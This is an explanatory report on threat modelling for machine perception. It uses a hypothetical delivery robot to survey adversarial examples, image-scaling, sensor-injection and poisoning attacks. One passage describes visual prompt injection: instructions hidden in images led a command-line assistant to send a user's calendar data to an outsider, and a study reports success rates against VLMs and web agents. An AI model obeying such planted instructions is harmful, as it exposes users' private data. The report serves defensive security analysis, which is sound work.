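# Threat modelling for machine perception: from manipulated inputs to decisions

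## What is a perception component, and what does it mean to model threats to it?

Machine perception is the use of computers to interpret data from cameras, microphones, range finders and other sensors. In most current systems, a learned model turns this data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of the vehicles in view, and other parts of the system act on that description. A model used this way is a *perception component*. Cars, pavement robots, face-recognition gates and software agents that work from screenshots all contain one.

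Threat modelling comes from computer security. A system's designer writes down who might attack it, what those people want, know and can do, and what harms could follow, then uses that list to choose protections. Perception makes this harder because most of what reaches a camera comes from a street or room the designer does not control. A person can change the system's input by changing the scene, without breaking into the system. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) describes the difficulty as one of expecting a model to predict correctly on inputs whose integrity nobody has verified.

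A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along pavements and crosses roads. It has two cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), a satellite positioning receiver and a stored map of the district. It reads street signs and notices with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Its software repeatedly chooses one of five actions: cross the road, wait, reroute, stop, or unlock the parcel compartment on arrival.

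### From the scene to the action

Suppose the robot stands at a kerb at dusk while a van approaches. Light from the van passes through a lens and becomes a grid of brightness values, and the lidar adds a cloud of measured distances. Preprocessing code corrects the exposure, crops and rescales the image, and discards stray lidar points. The learned model turns the result into a short description: a van, about twenty metres away, coming closer. A planning program combines this description with the one from half a second ago and with the map, which marks a crossing here. It picks *wait*, so the wheels stay still.

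Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, drew the same chain for machine learning in general, with a car's reading of a traffic sign as one illustration, and argued that an attacker can strike at any link in it. In symbols:

$$x = s(w, a), \qquad y = f(x), \qquad d = g(y, h)$$

Here $w$ is the state of the world and $a$ is the attacker's change, with $a = 0$ when nobody interferes. The function $s$ represents the sensors and their preprocessing, and $x$ is the sensor data as it reaches the model. The perception component $f$ takes $x$ and produces $y$, a description of the scene. The rest of the software, $g$, produces the decision $d$ from $y$ and $h$, where $h$ is memory and other data such as the map, the delivery order and earlier descriptions.

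The planner has access to $w$ only through this chain, and $f$ discards nearly all of its input. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) describes a car's perception as a function of this kind, which takes a full colour image and returns a class of traffic sign, a class of steering command, and a label and bounding box for any vehicle. A great many images must therefore yield the same description. The attacker needs only one image that yields the description they want and that they can bring about.

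An attacker succeeds when $d$ is what they want, and an error in $y$ is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. If the model mistakes the van for a lorry, the description is wrong but the robot still waits. An attacker who puts a real crate across the pavement can make the robot reroute, perhaps into an alley where they are waiting, even though the model describes the crate correctly. We therefore distinguish *model-level success*, where the model's output is wrong, from *system-level success*, where the whole system does what the attacker wanted.

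Recent threat models focus on the system's decisions. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) models a vehicle's software as a machine with a few states, such as parking, lane keeping and stopped, and gives the attacker a target state. If the target is the stopped state, the attacker's best policy is to make the camera model report a minor obstacle. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) concerns systems that use a learned model to predict an action's outcome and rely on that prediction when deciding. It measures harm by how often a doctored camera image reverses the result of a check on the prediction or makes the planner select the wrong option. For robots in general, the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) recommends asking whether perception errors lead to unsafe plans or physical actions, because classification accuracy alone doesn't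 show this.

### The four elements of a threat model

The usual form of a threat model for machine learning goes back to work at Berkeley on spam filters and intrusion detectors. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks along three axes: whether the attacker influences the training data or only probes a finished model, whether the attack lets something harmful through or makes the system unusable, and whether it targets particular inputs or any input. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defined a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added the theft of private information to the kinds of harm an attack can do. It also described a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker,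 possibly knowing that choice, picks a way to corrupt the data.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which credits both groups, also requires the goal to be stated as a quantity the attacker tries to maximise, which gives "the best attack" a definite meaning. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) assumes a rational adversary and derives the best strategy from the other elements. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) organises the framework into goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, the form most later work follows.

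Goals differ a great deal even for one small robot. Three people might want to interfere with it:

| Attacker | Wanted decision | Circumstances | A perception error that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Unlock, or stop in a quiet place | One robot with a valuable parcel | A side door passes for the delivery address |
| Prankster | Stop, wait or reroute | Any robot, at any time | Nearly any false obstacle or misread notice |
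| Someone who wants a collision | Cross | Only while a vehicle approaches | The vehicle is missing from the description |

The prankster has by far the easiest task, since many wrong descriptions lead to a halt and the timing hardly matters. The person who wants a collision needs the robot to make one particular decision within a few seconds, and fails if the robot stays put. In older terms, the prankster attacks *availability*, the system's usefulness to its legitimate users, while the thief and the would-be saboteur attack *integrity*, the correctness of what it does. Papernot and colleagues observe that availability hardly makes sense for a model on its own. Their example is a car whose doctored camera input forces it to halt and block a highway. The harm is to traffic, and inspecting the model's output would not reveal it.

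In Biggio and Roli's account, an attacker's knowledge covers the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. An attacker can also know about the rest of a deployed system. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of attacks on autonomous cars, grades knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of the whole system, and an attacker can have much of one and little of the other. The attacker in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* knows exactly how the vehicle moves from state to state but little about its models. A thief who has followed the delivery robot for a week is in roughly the same position, knowing a lot about $g$ but not $f$. A researcher who downloads a published vision model and attacks it at a desk knows a lot about $f$ but not $g$.

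Capability is the set of changes that the attacker can make, called the *action space* $A$, so that $a \in A$. For the robot, these changes might range from taping up a notice to interfering with a sensor. The attacker's own purposes rule out some changes. In Biggio and Roli's example, an attacker may rewrite malicious software only in ways that leave it working. Similarly, a thief cannot use a trick that makes passers-by call the police. Some attackers can also change $f$ itself by altering the training data, which is called *poisoning*. When a designer is unsure how much an attacker can do, Barreno and colleagues (2010) follow the custom of security research and prefer to overestimate.

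Strategy is what follows from the other three. Adapting Biggio and Roli's formula to decisions, and writing $U(d)$ for the value of a decision to the attacker, the best attack is

$$a^{*} \in \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U\big(g(f(s(w,a)),\,h)\big)\,\big]$$

The expectation is over everything the attacker cannot foresee, such as the weather, the exact angle of approach and, for an ill-informed attacker, the details of $f$ and $g$. The formula is useful to a defender even though few pranksters optimise anything, because it describes the worst that an attacker with this goal, knowledge and capability could do on average.

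An attack's success rate is almost meaningless without such a statement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the world, warns against comparing rates across threat models or objectives. A hidden trigger planted during training that produces one chosen action poses a different risk from a printed patch that makes a robot worse at its task, even if both attacks succeed 80 percent of the time.

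### Adversarial examples, and what the attacker knows

People deceived sensors and learned classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli cite Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints of a plastic-like material, and work from 2004 onwards by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek, who got spam past simple filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. More complex models also proved vulnerable, though some researchers had hoped they would resist. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025 percent of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier, and they suspected that the nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and colleagues showed otherwise by computing the gradient of such classifiers, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest, and following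 it to inputs that the classifiers got wrong. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same idea to defeat PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

Late in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found something similar in deep networks for image recognition while studying what such networks respond to. Changes to a picture too faint for a person to notice were enough to change a network's answer, though they had expected that this would take a visible change. They named the altered images *adversarial examples*.

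The term "adversarial example" has since widened. Goodfellow, who coined it while helping to write that paper, prefers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) to count any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not the change is small. On his definition, the model's answer is judged against the correct one, which human perception only approximates. An input counts even if it fails to fool the model, so one can measure a model's error rate on adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli go further and call the demand for minimal changes a misconception. Minimal changes are good for testing how unstable a model is, but an attacker with a purpose will change the input as much as the constraints allow, to get a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still uses the narrower definition and describes adversarial examples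 as similar to an original sample. The wider definition fits perception in the street better, because nobody there compares the thief's poster with an unaltered original.

An *untargeted attack* aims to cause any mistake, while a *targeted attack* aims to cause a specific one. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a face-recognition gate, who has to be mistaken for a person with access and gains nothing by being mistaken for a random stranger. Biggio and Roli call this kind of attack "error-specific" and reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users. This report follows Goodfellow's usage.

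In a *white-box attack* the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and in a *black-box attack* they have no knowledge of its internals. Many levels of access fall between the two, and Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for quite different ones. It matters whether the attacker can submit trial inputs, and whether they get back only a label or also the model's confidence. Even the attacker who knows least can guess that the robot's model was trained on pictures of streets and that it distinguishes vehicles from people.

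In a *transfer attack*, the attacker prepares an input on a model of their own and then uses it against the unknown one. This works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, Liu and colleagues built images to fool four image classifiers at once and tried them on a fifth they had left out. The fifth classifier's accuracy on those images fell to between 0 and 6 percent, depending on which one it was. These were untargeted attacks on image files, so we can infer little from them about how often a printed object would make a robot cross a road. But they do show that keeping $f$ secret is weak protection. Papernot adds that an insider can leak a secret model, a buyer can extract it from a device, and someone who can query it can train a close copy. A designer who assumes a white-box attacker is therefore often only slightly pessimistic.

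### Why test accuracy says little about security

Suppose the delivery robot's developers report that its model describes 99.9 percent of test scenes correctly. That figure estimates an average over scenes like those in the training data, with $a = 0$. The attacker is interested in the maximum over $A$, which can be terrible even when the average is excellent.

The ordinary accuracy test relies on two assumptions that, as Goodfellow explains, fail under attack. The first is that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, but an attacker deliberately picks unusual ones. The second is that each input is independent of the last, but an attacker who has found one that works can present it repeatedly. If the robots make a thousand road crossings a day and one description in a thousand is wrong, accident alone causes about one error a day, at an unpredictable place and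 usually without consequence. An attacker with a reliable trick can cause the error whenever they like, on every robot that runs the same software. In practice, light and viewing angle vary, so a physical trick will sometimes fail. The accuracy figure does not measure how often the trick works across those variations, so that rate has to be asked for separately.

Papernot and colleagues make the point more formally. The theoretical guarantees of supervised learning concern expected loss, and errors on inputs that almost never occur add almost nothing to it. A model could even score 100 percent while being wrong on every input that has zero probability under the test distribution. Most classifiers must also assign each input to one of the classes they learned, even when it belongs to none of them. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a model that predicts how a scene will develop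 can likewise keep fitting validation data while misleading the controller that relies on it.

A better measurement plots performance against the strength of the attack. Biggio and Roli call this plot a *security evaluation curve* and show one for the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had been trained to recognise 28 objects. Accuracy fell as the permitted change to the image grew, and the system classified a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup. A defence that rejected images unlike the training data helped against small changes but failed against larger ones, even when the altered image still looked nothing like a cup. The curves of two models can cross, so a designer who compares them only on clean data may choose the one that is less accurate under attack.

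### Attack and accident

Perception also fails when nobody is attacking. Low sun can hide a van from the robot's cameras, and so can a person with a mirror. NIST's taxonomy of attacks excludes failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, so it separates the two cases by cause, even though the sensor data $x$ may be identical. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model returned a single tag, "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he was looking for a setting that would fool the model, whereas the same result from a shopper's chance photograph would be an ordinary error.

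Whether a failure is accidental or deliberate affects what the analyst does next. The robot's operator can estimate the frequency of accidents from logs, and a hazard that arises once in ten million crossings may be tolerable. That rarity offers no protection against somebody who can arrange the circumstances. Both cameras and the lidar are unlikely to fail independently in the same second, but one person may be able to disturb all of them together. Accidents also do not respond to countermeasures, whereas Huang and colleagues describe adversaries who are patient and adapt.

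Safety and security analyses nonetheless start from the same list of every input that can reach a decision and every decision that could do harm. *Physical AI* uses the same definitions of risk for attacks as for natural failures, adding only that someone may now target the observations and models deliberately. Safety and security teams that keep separate lists can undo each other's work. *From bits to atoms* includes among its defences a rule that switches a robot to a safe mode when confidence in perception is low. For the delivery robot, that would usually mean stopping, which is sensible in fog. But the prankster could reliably stop the robot by lowering its confidence, and the thief could use the same method to choose where it stops.

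## Which inputs can reach a decision?

An attacker can influence the delivery robot without going near its cameras. The planner also relies on $h$, which includes the map, the delivery order and the robot's record of earlier journeys, and people outside the company supplied much of this information. An *input channel* is any path by which something outside the system can affect what it perceives or decides. Starting from the decisions and working backwards is a more dependable way to find these channels than listing the robot's sensors, which would miss everything in $h$.

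### Tracing backwards from a decision

The designer first lists the decisions that could do harm. For each one, they trace which values the software uses and what those values depend on, stopping only at data from a source they do not control.

Suppose the robot's *unlock* decision opens its parcel compartment when its estimated position matches the delivery address, the doorway in front of it matches a photograph that the customer uploaded, and somebody types the right code on its keypad. A remote operator can also open it by command. The designer then has four values to trace back to the places where somebody could interfere with them. The position estimate combines satellite signals, a count of wheel turns, and landmarks that the cameras match to the map. The satellite signals arrive by radio, so somebody nearby could transmit false ones. A person who lifts the robot onto a trolley can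 move it without turning its wheels. Landmark matching could be disrupted by changing the landmarks in the street or by altering the map at the firm that made it.

These branches all end outside the company's equipment. The company controls the camera but not the light that enters it. Digitally signing the map doesn't change this, because a signature shows that the map came from a particular firm and that nobody altered it on the way, but the firm may still have surveyed the street badly.

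The trace amounts to a graph, with an arrow from $u$ to $v$ whenever the software uses $u$ to compute $v$. If $E$ is the set of sources the designer does not control, the inventory for a decision $d$ is

$$I(d) = \{\, e \in E : \text{a path of arrows leads from } e \text{ to } d \,\}$$

The position, the doorway and the code must all be right for the robot to unlock, but the operator's command is enough on its own.

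Some arrows are easy to overlook because no message travels along them. If the robot stops whenever the lidar sends no data for half a second, the absence of data is an input, and anyone who can interrupt the lidar can trigger *stop*. The decision also depends on the model's learned parameters, so tracing its inputs leads back to the training data and the people who collected it. Some paths form loops because the planner compares each description of the scene with the previous one. The designer needs to follow each loop only once, but should record that a false reading can affect decisions after its cause has gone.

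The trace shows which inputs can reach a decision, but not how much control each one gives an attacker. In a car where one network turns all the sensor data directly into steering, every sensor reaches every decision, so the trace rules out very little. It would still identify inputs that a list of sensors omits, such as the training data and the map.

The usual alternative is to go through the system part by part and ask what could go wrong with each. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* does this for a small web service that recognises photographs of huskies. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool generated 96 threats from a diagram of the service, and the author notes that engineers often complain about the noise. The part-by-part method finds threats that tracing from decisions would miss, such as a stolen password that exposes private data without changing any decision.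 For perception, however, a designer with a list of 96 threats still has to work out which ones can make the robot cross a road, and that is most of the work.

### Drawing the paths

A data-flow diagram records the result. It shows outside parties, processing steps and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. A line across an arrow marks a *trust boundary*, a point where data passes from a source the designer does not control into a part of the system that relies on it. Leaving aside training data and software updates, the paths to *unlock* look like this, with ┊ for a trust boundary:

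```
satellites    ┊→ receiver ───────────┐
pavement      ┊→ wheel counter ──────┤
street        ┊→ cameras → model ────┼→ position ───────┐
map firm      ┊→ stored map ─────────┘                  │
street        ┊→ cameras → model ────┐                  ├→ unlock
customer      ┊→ uploaded photo ─────┴→ doorway match ──┤
person there  ┊→ keypad → code check ───────────────────┤
operator      ┊→ remote link ───────────────────────────┘
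```

Software engineers usually draw trust boundaries at network connections. Here, one boundary is at the front of the camera lens and another is where the wheels meet the ground.

Most of the skill in drawing a threat model diagram is deciding which arrows to include. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* includes a set of sketches that match on the left and differ on the right, so that the reader notices where the training data comes from. One sketch covers Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that repeated racist messages from Twitter. The author doubts that it accurately shows how Microsoft updated Tay, but drew it to show that no process checked the quality of incoming data.

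It also helps to note where no arrow exists. Embrace The Red considers an attacker who uploads many wrongly labelled photographs, but marks the threat as not applicable because the service never learns from uploads. If somebody later decides to train on uploads, that entry will become wrong, and without a written note people may forget to change it.

### Inputs that inventories miss

The output of another model can look like an internal fact even when an outsider controls it. When the robot's vision-language model reads a notice and sets a field called "pavement closed" to "yes", the route planner receives that value from another part of the same system, but the person who wrote the notice still controls it. Combining sensors can hide an outside influence in a similar way. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, note that if a vehicle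 merges camera and lidar data before checking either one independently, a disturbance in one stream can spread into the shared description. Merging the two only after each has produced its own result makes cross-checking easier but loses some of the benefit of reasoning about them together.

The map is also an input, although it was supplied long before the decision. Its makers, and anyone who can submit a correction to it, can affect where the robot treats crossing as permitted. A positioning error also makes the robot use the wrong part of the map, even when the map is accurate.

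Messages from other devices need the same treatment. Suppose a traffic signal broadcasts when it will change, and the company's robots share reports of blocked pavements. Signatures would let a robot reject messages from unknown senders. But if the prankster made one robot detect an obstacle that is not there, its report would still carry a valid signature, and the whole fleet would avoid that street.

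Memory lets an attacker affect a decision that the system makes later. If the robot stores which routes were blocked, its choice on Tuesday may depend on a crate that somebody left out on Monday. The designer therefore has to trace a stored value back to when the software wrote it, and treat anyone who could influence the value at that point as having access to the later decision.

A remote operator often sees the scene through the robot's own cameras, in compressed video. Asking the operator for help then adds a person's judgement but no independent view of the street, so whatever deceived the model may also deceive the person. The operator is also an input channel, since a thief could telephone the control room and claim to be a customer whose robot has jammed.

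Field data used for retraining can affect every decision at once. Papernot and colleagues warn that if a model keeps learning in service, an attacker can change it gradually by feeding it suitable inputs, as has often happened to spam filters and network-intrusion detectors. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, list retraining as a separate phase with its own poisoning attack. They also rank the access an attacker may have to training data, from reading it, to adding to it, to altering existing data. A passer-by can only add data, by staging scenes in front of the robot. But many developers prefer to retrain on recordings in which the system struggled. If the robot's developers do so, a person who repeatedly makes it hesitate also influences which recordings are used to retrain it.

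### When resizing changes the picture

*Image-scaling attacks* exploit cases where preprocessing changes the scene an image shows. Preprocessing looks harmless because it belongs entirely to the designer and is supposed to leave the scene unchanged.

Many image models accept pictures of only one size. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined nine models that were popular at the time and found that all of them had a fixed input size. NVIDIA's sample self-driving model, for example, took images of 200 by 66 pixels. The cameras that NVIDIA recommended for it produced frames from 320 by 240 to 1928 by 1208 pixels, so developers had to shrink each frame first.

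Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink an image, copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small image and discards the rest. At the largest of those camera sizes, it would use 13,200 of about 2.3 million pixels, or roughly 0.6 percent. An attacker who altered only those pixels would replace the small image entirely while leaving the large one almost unchanged to the eye. Other common methods average a few neighbouring pixels, which makes the attacker's calculation harder but still leaves most of the image with little or no influence on the result. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) identifies this unequal treatment of pixels as the root cause of these attacks.

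In Xiao and colleagues' main example, a person looking at the original file sees a sheep. The standard resizing step turns the image into a wolf, which the model correctly labels "White Wolf". In the notation of the first section, the attack takes place in $s$, before $f$ runs, so the attacker succeeds at the system level without any model-level error. Retraining $f$ to resist adversarial examples would not help. Checking the model's labels against its actual input would not help either, because the labels match that input.

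The researchers then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things and sent them to four commercial image-recognition services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every photograph. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60 percent of the photographs as sheep with over 0.9 confidence. The companies did not disclose their resizing settings, but only a few combinations are in common use, so the researchers could find the right one by trial in minutes. All four companies acknowledged the problem, and three had begun to fix it when the paper appeared.

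Image-scaling attacks, which earlier aimed to change a model's labels, have since been used to insert instructions. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images containing text that the user cannot see at full size but that appears when the image is shrunk. In one demonstration, a user uploaded such an image to Google's command-line assistant, which then sent the user's calendar data to an outsider. This worked partly because the configuration let the assistant use connected services without asking. The security firm demonstrated similar attacks on several other products but gave no success rates.

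*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for instructions hidden in images, and these suggest that the danger is mostly limited to very small images. On 300 test cases with very small images, the instructions succeeded 58.75 percent of the time on average against four commercial models. The rate fell to 17.68 percent at 128 by 128 pixels and 5.60 percent at 336 by 336. Against software agents that browse the web, only about 4 percent of attempts changed what the agent did. A system that gives its model reasonably large images is therefore much less exposed, though 4 percent may be enough for an attacker who can try as often as they like.

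Sources disagree somewhat about how to prevent image-scaling attacks. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) say the defence in *Adversarial Preprocessing* stops every variant of the attack, and they tested it against attackers who knew about it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* mentions prevention by area scaling, which averages whole blocks of pixels so that a few can't dominate. Trail of Bits advises against relying on a less vulnerable algorithm and prefers to limit the size of uploads, avoid shrinking them, and show users exactly what the model will receive. Both positions seem reasonable for different attacks. Averaging whole blocks defeats an attacker who depends on a few influential pixels, but not necessarily one who draws a picture whose coarse pattern means something different from its fine detail, because averaging preserves the coarse pattern.

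The delivery robot is mostly at risk from image files. Xiao and colleagues explain that cropping, blurring or rotating an image before it is resized can spoil the attack, and when a moving camera captures a poster from changing distances, the image undergoes changes similar to all three. The customer's doorway photograph, however, reaches the company as a file, with every pixel as the sender left it. An employee could look at the photograph and see the right door while the model compares the street with a different door.

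Resizing is only one step in this part of the system. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a survey of vehicle cameras, also describes attacks that work only on particular image processors, the circuits that turn a camera's raw readings into a picture. It finds that researchers have studied the security of this layer much less than the security of the other layers. A short list of known attacks on preprocessing may therefore reflect how few people have looked for them.

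### Energy that a sensor was not built to measure

A sensor may respond to physical quantities other than the one it is specified to measure. Fu and Xu (2018), in *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors*, define a *transduction attack* as one that exploits the physics of a sensor to manipulate its output or cause errors. They borrow a distinction from aircraft safety between front-door interference, which enters through components designed to receive signals, such as an antenna, and back-door interference, which enters through wiring and other components not designed to receive them.

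Encryption protects only the digital part of the path. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains that nothing can authenticate the measurement itself, or the analogue connection that carries it to the converter where it becomes a number. Fu and Xu add that a secure processor will sign false sensor data. They show a case in which electromagnetic interference drove a thermometer circuit to a reading of −1,409 degrees Fahrenheit, and the software displayed it even though it is far below absolute zero. In another case, sound from a video playing on a smartphone controlled the output of the phone's own motion sensor, so the attacker needed no separate transmitter.

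Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, offer a way to describe such attacks. Engineers already model a sensor as a series of stages, each with a *transfer function* that relates what goes in to what comes out. The formal model adds a term for the attacker at every stage. In simplified notation,

$$v_k = H_k(v_{k-1} + n_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

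where $v_0$ is the quantity the sensor should measure, $H_k$ is the transfer function of stage $k$, $n_k$ is what the attacker adds there, and $v_K$ is the reading that reaches the software. A designer who considers only $n_1$, and only in the form of the intended quantity, has considered one entrance out of many.

In *Light Commands* (2020), for example, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues aimed a laser at the microphones of voice assistants and varied its brightness in the pattern of a spoken command. The microphones responded as if the command had been spoken aloud. In the notation above, the light adds $n_1$ at the first stage, where the microphone should turn air pressure into voltage. A later filter that removes frequencies outside the range of speech doesn't help, because the false signal is within that range. The attack worked at up to 110 metres and between separate buildings. Many of the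 devices did not check who was speaking, so the researchers could use the attack to open doors with smart locks.

The experiment changes what belongs in the middle column of an inventory, which records who can reach each channel. For a microphone, that column should include anyone with a clear view of it, perhaps through a closed window, as well as the people within earshot whom a designer would naturally list. If the delivery robot ever accepts spoken commands, somebody in a flat across the road may be able to give them silently.

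*Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025), a systematic review of these attacks, warns that researchers tend to choose threat models that favour success, which may exaggerate how practical the attacks are. For example, a laser has to stay on a very small target, which is harder when the target is on a moving robot than on a speaker on a shelf. Designers cannot test every sensor against every form of energy, but they can start by asking, for each sensor, at which stage light, sound, vibration, heat or radio waves might enter. The answer can depend on how the sensor is installed. Fu and Xu report that one manufacturer responded to an acoustic attack on its motion sensors by telling customers how to attach them to a circuit board more securely.

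### Two published maps of the attack surface

Designers can use published maps to check an inventory of inputs, provided they know where each map came from. The general pipeline from Papernot and colleagues, which the first section described as the chain from sensor to action, covers both training and use, and includes tampering with the output as a separate possibility. Resizing has an obvious place in this pipeline.

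Gupta and Passerone's map is much more detailed and applies to the vision systems of connected vehicles. They began with sixteen attack points that other researchers had identified in biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, and matched each to parts of a vehicle. This gave them three attack surfaces: data, models and inputs. They placed eight types of attack on these surfaces and compared the access each requires. They found that the input surface is the most exposed, because a patch or printed sign is cheap and requires no access to the vehicle's software. They reached this conclusion by comparing effort and access, not by counting real attacks.

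The biometric starting point may explain some of the omissions. A fingerprint reader compares a person with a stored record and accepts or rejects them. It does not plan routes or use a street map, and it seldom consults other machines. Gupta and Passerone include received messages among the inputs, but they consider communication between vehicles only where it affects vision or depends on it. They do not treat satellite positioning or remote operators separately, and their eight attacks do not include sensors responding to the wrong kind of energy or resizing that changes the picture.

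They attribute a falsified output either to a deceptive input or to a corrupted model, and they place interception between the sensors and the processing software. This leaves a further gap, because it omits an attacker who alters the list of detected objects on its way from the model to the planner. Papernot and colleagues' simpler map includes that attack, but it shows a single chain with a single model, so it has no point where a map, a memory or a remote operator can influence the decision without passing through the model. A designer who used both maps would still have to trace the decisions to find those paths.

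### The delivery robot's inventory

Tracing all five of the robot's decisions gives the following inventory. It includes the traffic-signal messages, shared reports and remote operator introduced above.

| Channel | Who can reach it | Decisions it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Scene in front of the cameras | Anyone in the street, including people who left something there earlier | All five |
| Text on signs and notices | Anyone who can put up a notice | Wait, reroute, stop |
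| Light returning to the lidar | People nearby with a suitable object or light source | Cross, wait, reroute, stop |
| Satellite signals | Anyone who can transmit close to the robot | Cross, reroute, unlock |
| Wheel-turn count | Anyone who can lift or drag the robot | Reroute, unlock |
| Stored map | The map firm, company staff, people who submit corrections | Cross, reroute, unlock |
| Delivery order and doorway photograph | The customer, or anyone with access to the customer's account | Reroute, unlock |
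| Keypad | The person standing at the robot | Unlock |
| Messages from traffic signals and other robots | Their owners, and anyone who deceives or takes over one of them | Cross, wait, reroute |
| Record of earlier journeys | Anyone who influenced the robot on a previous day | Wait, reroute |
| Remote operator | Control-room staff, and anyone who can deceive them or use their connection | All five |
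| Recordings that return to training | People along the route, and the staff or contractors who label the data | All five, after the next update |
| Software and model updates | Developers and suppliers | All five |
| Unintended energy reaching a sensor | Depends on the sensor and how it is mounted, possibly people some distance away | Any decision that uses that sensor |

Nine of these rows list inputs to the position, doorway and code checks for *unlock*: the scene, the satellites, the wheels, the map, the order, the keypad, the training recordings, the software updates and any unintended energy. A thief in the street would have to satisfy all three checks at the same time and place. The operator can open the compartment alone, so the thief could instead make a convincing telephone call to the control room.

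## How much of the scene can an attacker control?

Anyone in the street can change part of what the robot's cameras see. Someone who puts up a poster controls one flat rectangle of the scene until somebody takes it down. They don't control the daylight on the poster, the rest of the street, or the angle from which the robot approaches. Much of the research on vision models assumes instead that the attacker can change every pixel of an image, but only very slightly. A designer using those results needs to know which action space each one assumes.

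### Five action spaces

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts action spaces by what a human observer would accept and by whether the attacker picks the starting input. The first case below is hypothetical, and the others follow the paper's.

| Action space | What the attacker may do | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter an input they did not choose, so slightly that a person comparing both versions sees no difference | Tampering with a customer's doorway photograph while a clerk holds the original |
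| Content-preserving change | Alter an input they did not choose, in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Present anything that a person would take for a real input | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras and patrolling guards |
| Content-constrained input | Present anything that carries the required content | Sending spam, which still has to advertise something |
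| Unconstrained input | Present anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone in private |

Which row applies depends largely on who sees the attack. Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped or refilmed picture. The guards, who work for the defender, don't know the banned faces but will stop anyone whose face is covered, so a disguise has to look like an ordinary face. Without guards, the attackers can wear whatever they like in front of the same cameras. Similarly, an attacker on the delivery robot's street has more freedom at three in the morning than at noon, because fewer people are likely to be watching.

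Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, because a subtle attack lasts longer and is easier to deny, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can usually use a less subtle one. Image-scaling attacks don't need an indistinguishable change either. The person who opens the file sees nothing odd, but has no original to compare it with, so any ordinary-looking picture would do. The attack therefore belongs in the third row.

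It matters a great deal who chooses the starting point. Suppose the person who wants a collision plans to make a vehicle disappear from the robot's description. If they depend on passing traffic, they must find a trick that works on whatever vehicle comes along. If they will drive the vehicle themselves, they can look for one that the model already misses, and may not need to alter it at all. Gilmer and colleagues call this approach the *test set attack*, because the attacker changes nothing and hopes that an ordinary input will produce an error. If a model misses one vehicle in a thousand, and the misses are independent, then the chance of finding at least one among $n$ vehicles is

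$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n,$$

which passes one half at about 700 vehicles. The researchers collected similar cases from users of a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Without any apparent expertise in machine learning, people had fooled it with pictures of things like a granola bar and a traffic cone.

### The norm-bounded problem

Most research on defences uses a narrower formulation. The researcher takes an image from the test data and searches for the small change that does the most damage:

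$$\delta^{*} \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

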